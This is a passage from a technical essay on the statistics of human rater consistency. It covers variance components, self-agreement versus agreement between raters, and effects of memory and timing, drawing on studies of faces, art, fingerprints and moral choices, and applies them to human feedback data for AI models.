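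The same approach works for ranking AI systems instead of individual responses. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three raters scored emoji summaries of 290 sentences. Under the usual kind of test, which treats those raters as the only ones of interest, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of systems were significant, but none remained significant when the researchers treated the raters as a sample. In their decision study, the systems' average scores had a reliability of 0.336, and they calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. With only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough, because adding sentences doesn't average out a rater's liking for a particular system.

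Even 27 is probably too optimistic. The system-by-rater mean square in this study (20.25) is larger than the system mean square (11.85), so the subtraction method gives a negative estimate for the system component, which an analyst would normally set to zero. The reported reliability must therefore be based on a larger estimate of how much the systems differ. It is safer to conclude that these data contain no clear evidence of a difference between the systems that other raters would also see.

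### When the occasion has its own effects

The model so far treats a rater's two judgments as interchangeable. But if all raters make their first judgments in one week and their second in another, the scores may differ between weeks. Everyone might score higher the second time (an occasion effect), one rater might become stricter (occasion-by-rater), or a news story might make one response look better to everybody (occasion-by-item). The model counts all of these as residual. When occasions are crossed with items and raters, an analyst can give each of these effects its own component. Only the three-way interaction of occasion, rater and item stays in the residual, unless raters also judge items more than once within each occasion.

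Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this fuller model. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, on seven-point scales, and to do so again a week later. Half followed their own taste, and the other half estimated other people's. The components for the first group were:

| Source | Paintings | Faces |
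|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater-by-item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Occasion | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Occasion-by-rater | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Occasion-by-item | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The three occasion terms add up to less than 2% for both paintings and faces, so the simpler model would have given almost the same results. However, the occasion-by-rater term was 4.1% among women estimating other people's taste in faces, which suggests that some of them changed their idea of what others find attractive, or how they used the scale.

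These components can also be used to check the correlation formulas. For the women following their own taste, the formulas give between-rater correlations of about 0.19 for paintings and 0.50 for faces, and self-correlations of about 0.73 and 0.79. Across both groups, Leder and colleagues measured between-rater correlations of 0.19 to 0.21 for paintings and 0.48 to 0.58 for faces, and average self-correlations of 0.71 and 0.80.

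Brennan warns that comparing a rater's self-correlation with the correlation between raters can mislead if the occasions don't match. When raters judge on the same day, any effect of that day on the items influences all their ratings and counts as agreement between them. A self-correlation across two weeks doesn't include this shared effect. It is fairer to correlate one rater's first judgments with another rater's second ones.

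### Shared taste and personal taste

Components such as Leder's offer an answer to the old question of whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed the beholder index, which is the personal share of all lasting taste:

b1 = σ²_RI / (σ²_RI + σ²_I)

b2 = (σ²_RI + σ²_R) / (σ²_RI + σ²_R + σ²_I)

An index above 0.5 means that personal taste outweighs shared taste. Neither version of the index, b1 or b2, includes the residual, so inconsistency doesn't count as taste. In the worked example, b1 is 0.33 and b2 is 0.40. In Leder's group that rated by their own taste, b1 was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. Estimating other people's taste lowered it to 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces.

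The two versions exist because the rater term is ambiguous. Someone who gives high ratings may like everything more, or may just use the scale differently, for example by treating 4 as an average mark. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* uses the cautious version, which infers personal taste only from the rater-by-item term. That is a sensible default for human feedback too, since a developer can rarely tell which explanation applies to a given rater.

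To check the index, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* included a question on which raters would be expected to differ, which was how much each face looked like their own mother or father. For unfamiliar faces, b1 was 0.82 on this question, 0.55 for dominance, 0.31 for attractiveness and 0.18 for age. This order is as expected, though only ten people rated each trait.

The index depends on the items as much as on the raters. If the responses in the worked example had differed more in quality, so that σ²_I was 1.2 instead of 0.6, b1 would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.20 without any change in the raters' tastes. Raters will therefore appear to agree more when they compare strong and weak models than when they compare several strong ones. Leder and colleagues chose paintings and faces that varied widely in appeal to avoid overstating personal taste.

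### A test with faces, objects and random patterns

Martinez, Funk and Todorov (2020) tested the whole method on items for which they knew roughly what result to expect. Each of 124 people recruited online rated the beauty of 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 grids of randomly colored squares on a seven-point scale. Everyone then rated the same items again in a new order.

| Items | Raters | Self-correlation | Between-rater correlation |
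|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 40 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Random patterns | 44 | 0.07 | −0.002 |

People had fairly stable opinions about the objects but didn't share them, whereas they had almost no stable opinions about the patterns. The last column alone doesn't show this difference, because objects and patterns look equally poor there.

Ratings of faces had sizable item and rater-by-item variance components. Ratings of objects had a large rater-by-item component but almost no item component. For the patterns, only the rater component was large. People can therefore differ consistently in how high they rate even when their ratings of individual items are close to random, so a large rater component is not evidence of meaningful opinions.

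The researchers had picked the objects because people disagreed about their beauty, but agreement was very high when other participants rated how dangerous the same objects looked. Variance components depend on the question as well as on the items and raters, so an analyst shouldn't assume that those for "Which response is more helpful?" also hold for "Which response is safer?"

### How many raters, items and repeats the estimates need

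Martinez and colleagues then simulated 356,400 sets of ratings to see how precise the estimates are. They varied the number of raters from 20 to 100, the number of items from 10 to 60, and both correlations from 0 to 0.9, always with two judgments per rater and item. Precision improved quickly at first and leveled off at around 60 raters and 30 items. Using few items made the estimate of self-correlation particularly imprecise. With 10 items and 100 raters, it was no better than with 20 items and 20 raters.

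The figures of 60 raters and 30 items are a rule of thumb for the study as a whole, not a strict threshold. Extra items mostly improved the estimate of the item component, while extra raters mostly improved the estimates of the rater and rater-by-item components, provided there were more than ten items. The simulations also assumed that raters' average scores and their agreement with one another stayed much the same between the first and second judgments, and they covered only a limited range of differences between items. Feedback datasets with thousands of items but only three to five raters per item are very different from the designs that Martinez and colleagues simulated.

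To test the effect of repeats, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment in which 19 students rated 66 faces and 25 others rated 66 objects, ten times each. Averaging more of a rater's judgments raised the self-correlation for faces from 0.59 to 0.85 and the between-rater correlation from 0.38 to 0.49. Because correlations depend on how many repeats go into each average, they can't be compared directly across studies with different numbers of repeats. When the researchers analyzed every rating separately, the average values of the variance components hardly changed as repeats were added, and the estimates became steadier.

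When the researchers used only two of the ten rounds, the estimated shared portion of taste in faces ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 depending on which two they chose, so the same people could appear to have mostly personal or mostly shared taste. The estimates became stable at about six rounds. Some of that stability arises because any six of the ten rounds overlap heavily with any other six, and using all ten would give only one estimate. The researchers also used the same 19 students and 66 faces throughout, so they couldn't measure how much the estimates would change with new ones. Two rounds are enough to separate the components, and a study that can't run more can report a range for each estimate, as Martinez and colleagues recommend.

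### When raters judge different items

Few feedback projects have every rater judge every item, and what they can measure depends on which raters judge the same items. If each item has a separate group of raters, an analyst can't separate leniency from taste. A low score might come from a strict rater or from one who disliked that response, and the rater judged no other items that could show which. In the worked example, leniency and taste would merge into a single component of 0.4. Repeated ratings would still separate this component from the 0.5 of inconsistency.

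Leniency then affects rankings too, because some items happen to get stricter raters than others. When each item has its own five raters, who each judge it once, the reliability of a ranking falls from 0.79 to 0.77, which is also the value of Φ in the crossed design. If the raters differed as much as those in *Two Emojis of Difference*, reliability would fall much further.

When each item has only one rater, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the item's quality can't be separated from the rater's taste, and repeated ratings measure only the rater's consistency.

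In many projects, raters share some items but not all. The mean-square formulas do not work unmodified on such data, because they rely on equal numbers of ratings in every cell. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* notes that few free programs can handle these data within generalizability theory. General software for mixed-effects models often can. These models estimate all the components together by finding the values that best fit the available ratings. In the balanced data of Leder and colleagues, mixed-effects models and the mean-square formulas gave nearly the same components.

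*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits two models that divide the variation in ratings of dialogues with a recommendation system. The first has only a dialogue term and a residual, so the residual includes differences in leniency between raters. The second adds a rater term to capture leniency. Neither has a rater-by-dialogue term, so in both models the residual combines a rater's taste for particular dialogues with that rater's inconsistency.

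### Choices instead of ratings

When raters choose between two responses, analysts often use a logistic mixed-effects model. It describes the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other:

log(P / (1 − P)) = mean + item + rater + rater-by-item

P is the chance that a rater picks response A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of picking A equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so this model is in effect Bradley-Terry with extra terms for the rater. It has no separate residual because P already allows for randomness in each choice, so a rater with a 70% chance of picking A will sometimes pick B. To compare components as shares of a total, analysts usually give this randomness a variance of π²/3 (about 3.29), the variance of the standard logistic distribution. As with ratings, separating a rater's taste from this randomness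 takes more than one answer per rater and item.

Variance components on the log-odds scale are not the same as τ, because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. Adding one point to the log-odds moves a 50% chance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. An analyst can avoid this complication by coding the choices as +1 and −1 and using the ordinary mean-square formulas. The sum σ²_R + σ²_RI then estimates the average τ across items, though the estimates are less informative about individual items because raters' answers vary more on evenly split items than on one-sided ones.

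The rater term also has a different meaning in comparisons. A rater's leniency cancels out, so the term measures the rater's preference for whatever A stands for. If A is always the response on the left, the term measures a habit of picking the left side. If A always comes from the same model, it measures a preference for that model. A rater's preference for short responses would appear in the rater term only if the shorter response was usually on the same side or from the same model. Otherwise it would appear in the rater-by-item term.

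In a recent example, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories, one written by a model trained to reason at length and the other by a model without that training. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities, including empathy and authenticity. The researchers fitted 18 logistic models, one for each of these six judgments in each of three match-ups between language models.

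Raters' preferences for one kind of model varied more than the pairs did in 12 of the 18 fits, with a median component of 0.38 for raters and 0.28 for pairs. A component of 0.38 means that if the average rater has no preference, a rater one standard deviation above average picks the reasoning model about 65% of the time. Individual raters picked the reasoning models between 37% and 80% of the time overall. A rater with no preference would almost never reach 80% over 60 pairs by chance, so at least some of these differences are real.

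Agreement was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The researchers attribute this to real differences in what readers value, partly because their checks on the raters' work found no sign of carelessness. The evidence supports this explanation for raters' leanings toward one kind of model. But when the randomness of choice is counted as a variance of 3.29, the median components for raters and pairs together make up only about 17% of the total. The rest combines taste for particular stories with choices that might have gone the other way on another day, and the study can't separate the two because each rater saw each pair only once.

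## How often do people give the same answer twice?

People change their minds about chatbot responses fairly often. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third of the second answers no longer favored the same response. The strength of the first preference partly predicted whether it would last.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
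| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 78% for the overall rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because only ten people supplied the comparisons and one or two unusually inconsistent raters could have shifted the result. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain it. Even so, the researchers responded to the gap by testing their reward model only on pairs where the rater had called one response "much better".

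Raters could also answer "about the same", and a repeat with that answer counted as a change. If the second answers had been unrelated to the first, with 18% ties as in the main study and the rest split evenly, about 41% would have matched. The actual rate was well above that, at 68%. Some of the 24 changes may have been slight preferences that became ties on the repeat.

In each of these pairs, only one response drew on personal details about the rater. For each rater, a language model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which those details made the most difference. In ordinary feedback data, the two responses in a pair can be much more alike, and raters might choose between them less consistently.

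### Other judgments of model outputs

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Each rater saw three pairs again in the same session, with the order of the responses reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same score 16 times out of 24 for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point.

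Different raters' scores for overall similarity differed by more than one point in 22% of comparisons, but no rater's score changed that much in 24 repeats. With so few repeats, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be as high as about 12%. That is still below 22%, so some of the wider gaps between raters probably reflect lasting differences in how they judge similarity. However, the repeats came so soon that raters may have remembered their first scores.

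Studies of AI-generated images provide even less data. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three raters each judged three items twice, so the reported self-agreement of 89% means eight of nine answers matched. One more changed answer would have lowered it to 78%. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, a single rater scored images again after six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, which the researchers describe as moderate.

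Larger studies are hard to find. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper about inconsistency in AI judges, notes that existing benchmarks contain no data on how consistent their human raters are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about widely used feedback datasets. It does report some repeats in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, including cases where one person gave the same response very different scores.

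### Four language tasks, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues measured both self-agreement and between-rater agreement on the same items, which makes their experiment more informative than those above. They took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, choosing ones that the original raters had disagreed about. Raters recruited online judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment), and whether a given expression referred to something (anaphora). Two weeks later they labeled the same items again. Of the 30 people who started, the results cover the 16 who finished both rounds of all four tasks.

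| Task | Labels | Between-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Lasting share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the two disagreement rates equals τ/2, and the last column applies this identity. In the offensive-language task, two different raters disagreed 31.7% of the time, and the same rater gave two different answers 25.6% of the time. The gap is 6.1 points, so the average τ is about 0.12. That gap is 19% of the disagreement between raters, so only about a fifth of their disagreement was persistent. The rest was no greater than raters' disagreement with themselves.

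With three labels there is no single τ. The gap is instead the variance across raters in the long-run probability of using each label, summed over the three labels.

Entailment had by far the largest lasting share, even though researchers usually consider it an objective task. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks, entailment and anaphora, but the results didn't support this. Offensive language and anaphora had the highest agreement both within and between raters.

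Self-agreement was low across raters, not just among a few careless people. Individual rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. Their standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce one of about 3 points with 200 items per rater. Abercrombie and colleagues also cite an earlier hate speech study, run on the same platform over a similar period, that found self-agreement of 74.5%.

But everyone may have been careless some of the time, which would hide lasting disagreement. If raters had clicked at random on one judgment in ten, the lasting share for offensive language would have been about 27% without those clicks, instead of 19%.

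The experiment was also small. Each rate for offensive language varies across items with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so with 50 items its standard error is about two points, which matters when the gap is only six. Because the items were chosen for being disputed, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary data. On easier items, both kinds of agreement would almost certainly be higher, and the lasting share could be higher or lower.

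### Sorting items by the two kinds of agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a matrix for interpreting disagreement, which sorts items by whether within-rater and between-rater agreement are each high or low. This version adds the share of their 200 items in each cell.

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Subjective (14.5%) | Straightforward (40%) |
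| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changing values (9%) |

If raters stick to their answers but differ from one another, they probably have different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be unclear or hard, or the raters may be doing a poor job. Abercrombie and colleagues expected few items with high between-rater agreement and low self-agreement, since raters who answer inconsistently would agree with each other only by luck or through a shared error. They gave one exception, which is when an event such as the #MeToo movement changes many people's values between the two rounds of rating.

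To test the matrix, two researchers with backgrounds in language technology labeled every item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved disagreements by discussing them with a third. If the matrix were right, the items they labeled ambiguous would have had lower self-agreement than the subjective ones. Instead, self-agreement and agreement between raters were both nearly the same across the three groups (p = 0.26).

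This is a weak test, though, because the experts often disagreed on the labels. Before discussion, their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. The measurements of individual items were also noisy, since each item's self-agreement was estimated from 16 repeats, with a standard error of about 11 points. For offensive language, this noise accounts for roughly half of the variation between items, so many items are probably in the wrong cell. The matrix is a reasonable hypothesis, but no evidence supports it yet, and 16 repeats per item are too few to classify individual items with it.

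### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

Repeating each item more times shows much more clearly how consistent people's answers are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second and larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterward and obesity. Raters made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

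Six of the scenarios appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study, so a rater could judge the same one up to 20 times. To make the repeats harder to notice, the researchers switched the patients between left and right and changed the order of their features. They discarded sessions in which a rater failed an attention check and analyzed only raters who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

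Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six scenarios to be uncontroversial. Raters in the second study made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on these, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Of the 52 raters, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six scenarios. In the first study, which described patients by four simpler features, raters made their usual choice 90% to 95% of the time on the scenarios meant to be controversial. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict.

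Boerstler and colleagues measured *stability*, the share of a rater's answers that went to whichever patient that rater chose more often, so these percentages are not self-agreement rates. Stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average. The published means and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same rater to a controversial scenario would match about 80% of the time.

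In one controversial scenario, the answers split 53% to 47%, so two different raters would disagree about half of the time, while a rater would disagree with themselves only about a fifth of the time. More than half of the disagreement between raters therefore came from different priorities that persisted across ten sessions. The same is true of the other two controversial scenarios.

### Fingerprint examiners

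Trained people are still inconsistent on questions that have a correct answer. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 professional examiners on 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them that they had seen the pairs before. The examiners decided whether the prints came from the same finger or different fingers, or reached no conclusion. They repeated about 90% of their decisions when the prints came from the same finger and 86% when they came from different ones.

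Most changes were about whether there was enough information to decide. For prints from different fingers, all 91 changes in a random sample of 645 decisions were between "different fingers" and "no conclusion". On these prints, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another, so about 30% of the disagreement between examiners came from lasting differences between them.

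The researchers knew the right answers, so they could also check whether examiners repeated their mistakes. Examiners had wrongly ruled out a match in 226 of the retested decisions, and they made the same mistake again in 68 of them (30%). The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have made it 19% of the time, so examiners were more likely to repeat their own mistakes than to share a colleague's.

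### Close calls change more often

In all of these studies that compare clear and close cases, raters changed their answers more often on the close ones. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this. If a rater gives two responses equal scores, two independent choices between them match half the time. A gap of one point in scores raises self-agreement to 61%, two points to 79% and three points to 91%.

Boerstler and colleagues tested this idea. They used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each rater placed on each feature, then calculated how far apart the two patients were by those weights. On the controversial scenarios, raters' answers were more stable when the patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). The estimated weights drew partly on answers to the repeated scenarios, which may have inflated the correlation somewhat.

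Complexity explains the results less well. In one of the uncontroversial scenarios, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial ones, and raters were still 99% stable. Haste doesn't explain the results well either. Raters took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in one scenario, compared with 9.1 for their usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so few of the inconsistent answers can have been misclicks.

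The fingerprint examiners rated the difficulty of each comparison. They repeated 92% of their identifications when they considered the comparison easy or moderate, but 69% when they considered it difficult. Disagreement among examiners predicted changed decisions even better. On 257 matching pairs, the examiners all initially agreed on whether to make an identification, and at least one later changed that decision on only 2 of those pairs. On the other 132 pairs, where they had initially disagreed, at least one examiner changed the decision on 44.

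The chatbot comparisons fit this pattern, but 75 repeats are too few to establish it for preferences between responses. If it does hold for these preferences, a single label is least reliable on pairs where raters disagree with each other, and the overall rate at which a project's raters repeat their own answers depends heavily on how many such pairs it includes.

### Comparing rates across studies

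These results should not be averaged into a general rate of human consistency, because they define a match differently. The 68% for chatbot preferences counts any answer that favors the same response, while the 67% for overall similarity counts only the exact same score out of five. Accepting scores within one point would have raised the similarity rate to 100%. The measure used for kidney allocation would raise the chatbot figure from 68% to 84%, because with only two answers it scores a match as 100% and a mismatch as 50%.

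In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered 49 survey questions twice, about four weeks apart. After the researchers subtracted each question's average, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.61. This means that about 61% of the variation between people on a typical question was lasting, not that 61% of the answers were the same.

How consistently a person answers can depend heavily on the question, even when the text and scoring method stay the same. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's three readings of each of three Sumerian myths, done five weeks to ten months apart. The expert divided each myth into segments and gave every segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". Kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity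 can't explain the low agreement. One reader is too few to show that others would behave the same way.

The intervals also run from minutes to several months, which affects both memory and how much people have really changed.

The lasting share of disagreement is a fairer basis for comparison than the raw rates, because it sets each group's self-agreement against its own between-rater agreement:

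lasting share = (self-agreement − between-rater agreement) / (1 − between-rater agreement)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses between-rater agreement where kappa uses chance agreement. For ratings and survey answers, the equivalent is the part of the variance between people on the same item that persists when they answer again. Leder and colleagues' variance components also provide this.

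| Judgments | Interval | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of disputed texts | Two weeks | 15% |
| Anaphora in disputed texts | Two weeks | 18% |
| Offensiveness of disputed texts | Two weeks | 19% |
| Fingerprints from different fingers | Seven months | About 30% |
| Entailment between disputed sentences | Two weeks | 34% |
| Controversial kidney allocations | Up to two weeks | About 55% |
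| Survey answers | Four weeks | 61% |
| Attractiveness of faces | One week | 65% |
| Liking for abstract paintings | One week | 71% |

The shares are still not strictly comparable, because the items and intervals differed, but the contrast is large. Most of the disagreement over how to label disputed texts was variation that also appeared when the same person answered twice, whereas most of the disagreement about personal taste or moral priorities remained when people answered again. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses involves both kinds of judgment, since a rater may be checking facts and instructions as well as expressing a taste. The three-day retest can't show how much of each is involved, because it had only one rater for each pair.

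## What can spoil a repeated judgment?

The formula for τ from Saravanan and colleagues gives too high an estimate if raters remember their first judgments. It gives too low an estimate if raters change before the second judgment, for example by becoming more skilled, because the change makes them look too inconsistent.

### Memory

Suppose raters truly disagree with themselves on 30% of repeats and with each other 40% of the time. The gap equals τ/2, so τ is 0.20. Now suppose raters remember their first answer and copy it on 30% of repeats, chosen at random. Only the other 70% of repeats can reveal a change, so measured self-disagreement falls to 0.7 × 30%, or 21%. Disagreement between raters is still 40%, so the estimate of τ rises to 2 × (0.40 − 0.21) = 0.38, nearly double the true value.

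If raters copy a share c of their earlier answers from memory, the estimate of τ is too high by 2c times their true rate of self-disagreement. The error is therefore largest where raters are least consistent. For example, raters with no lasting differences, who disagree with themselves and with each other 40% of the time, would appear to have a τ of 0.24 if they copied 30% of their answers. The error is smaller if raters mainly remember their firm opinions, since they would have repeated those answers anyway.

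An analyst who knew c could correct the error by dividing 21% by 0.7. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) describes one attempt to measure c, a survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. Participants answered a question, moved on to others, then saw the first one again and tried to reproduce their answer. After an allowance for lucky guesses, about 17% had reproduced it from memory, though fewer might do so without being asked.

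Pombo and colleagues ran seven experiments of their own on repeated ratings. In the first, 50 people used a slider to rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs from 1 to 7. Each photograph came with an arbitrary name, such as Liv or Paul. Participants rated the photographs a second time and, in a separate round, saw only the names and rated the photographs from memory. The researchers treated a repeated rating as a blend of memory and fresh impression, with more weight on whichever is more reliable. This gives:

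1/σ_I² = 1/σ_R² − 1/σ_M²

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the change from the first rating to the repeat, and σ_M is the same measure for ratings made from memory alone. The formula estimates σ_I, the standard deviation if raters relied on a fresh impression alone. A later experiment used sets of one photograph and sets of nine.

| Photographs in the set | Repeat (σ_R) | Memory alone (σ_M) | Fresh impression (σ_I) |
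|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.91 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

When people rated a single photograph and then rated it again, memory reduced the measured standard deviation by more than half. The effect was much smaller with nine or more photographs, and ratings of how squashed an ellipse looked gave a similar result. Pombo and colleagues call this smaller effect a negligible 10% increase in variance, but their own figures show that the standard deviation increases by roughly 10%. The variance, which is what goes into a variance component, increases by about 20% with 75 photographs and 30% with nine.

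Even that correction may be too small. An arbitrary name is a poor reminder of a photograph, so someone who sees the photograph itself again may recall their rating much better. The experiments also didn't involve text. A rater who spends several minutes comparing two chatbot responses might remember their verdict, or the reason for it, for longer than they would remember a rating of one picture among many.

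Even after the correction, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the set size raised to the power 0.15. Larger sets also meant longer waits, so the experiment can't show whether set size or waiting time caused the increase. Either way, self-agreement measured after nine other items is not directly comparable with self-agreement measured after 75.

### The items in between

A rating can also depend on the item just before it. In four of the experiments, people rated 75 items, then rated them twice more, once in the same order and once in a scrambled order. If the preceding item matters, scrambling should make the repeats more variable.

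| Items | Same order | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sunsets | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| One model in a fashion shoot | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Ellipses | 0.92 | 1.03 |

The figures are standard deviations of the change from the first rating. Scrambling raised the variance by a statistically significant amount only for the fashion shoot (about 12%) and the ellipses (about 25%), where the items were most alike. Ratings of these items moved toward the previous item's rating, by about 0.2 points for every point of that rating.

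In feedback tasks, a rater may score several responses to one prompt in a row, and neighboring responses can influence each score. If the repeats come in the same order, that influence recurs and can look like a lasting opinion. Changing the order makes the influence vary between repeats, so it is correctly counted as within-rater variation.

### The wait between judgments

A longer wait gives raters more time to forget, and consistency falls as the wait grows. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) studied raters who linked Chinese characters to the matching words in an English translation, then did the same task again later. A rater's second set of links matched the first with a score of 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month, so the mismatch roughly tripled between one week and one month. After a month, raters matched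 their own earlier work about as well as two senior raters matched each other (91% to 96%, depending on the text).

*Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found the same trend over shorter waits. Raters scored 180 words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), then scored them again a few minutes to a few days later. The second score differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and differences became more common as the wait grew.

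Either forgetting or real changes of mind would produce this decline, and neither study can separate the two explanations. A longer wait gives a more accurate figure if early repeats match because raters remember their answers, but a shorter wait is better if raters' views are shifting.

Real changes of mind lower the estimate of τ. Suppose there is no copying in the earlier example, but by the second occasion a fifth of the raters have changed their views so much that their new answers are no closer to their old ones than another rater's would be. Self-disagreement is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%, and the estimate of τ falls from 0.20 to 0.16. In a sense 0.16 is correct, because it measures the disagreement that lasted until the second occasion. But it understates how divided the raters were on the first occasion and counts their changes of mind as inconsistency.

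Having raters judge the same item a third time helps distinguish passing inconsistency from changes of view. Passing inconsistency lowers agreement equally between any two occasions, but changes of view accumulate, so the first and third answers will match less often than answers from neighboring occasions. The waits need to be long enough for raters to forget their earlier answers, since copying the most recent one would produce the same pattern.

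Timing may also affect agreement between raters. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters labeled tweets on their own schedules. Kappa was 33 points lower for tweets whose labels came more than a day apart than for those labeled within the same minute. The gap may not be the cause, because gaps were not randomized and were longest in later batches, when the raters also faced academic deadlines. Still, an analyst who compares same-day repeats with labels that different raters gave weeks apart risks overstating τ.

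### Learning on the job

Raters also change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. The raters included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch.

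Self-agreement was 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between raters was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula for the lasting share, about 18% of the disagreement between raters was persistent, similar to the figures for offensive language and anaphora in disputed texts.

Some of the changes were too systematic to be momentary inconsistency. The raters applied almost the same number of labels in the last round as in the first (1,816 against 1,821), but they used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. They seem to have changed how they distinguished the two. Their median time per dialogue also fell from 5.5 to 4.7 minutes, and they felt more confident, although they reported a heavier workload.

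It is harder to say whether the raters became more accurate. The experts were more consistent than the non-experts (0.514 against 0.394), and only the experts came to agree slightly more with one another. Markiewicz and colleagues also found that language models did slightly better with labels from the last round than with labels from the first. But the models were tested on labels that the same raters had given between those two rounds. The last-round labels may have helped because they reflected the same settled habits as the test labels, without being any closer to the truth.

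This kind of learning lowers self-agreement, so the estimate of τ is too low for trained raters. The raters in this study also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, which may explain some of the change. A developer who wants to know how experienced raters behave should let them practice before collecting either judgment.

Conditions can change so much between rounds of scoring that the results don't fit the usual model. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores correlated with each other at only 0.09 to 0.24. When two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. If conditions had stayed the same, raters should have matched themselves at least as well as they matched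 each other. Subtracting within-rater variation from between-rater variation here would give a negative value for taste.

The choice of texts may have contributed. Some of the 250 texts were ones on which the raters had first differed by more than 50 points, and a gap that large is often partly due to a slip that won't recur. Texts repeated because the same raters disagreed about them will tend to show more agreement the second time, even if the raters have learned nothing.

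### Fatigue and working conditions

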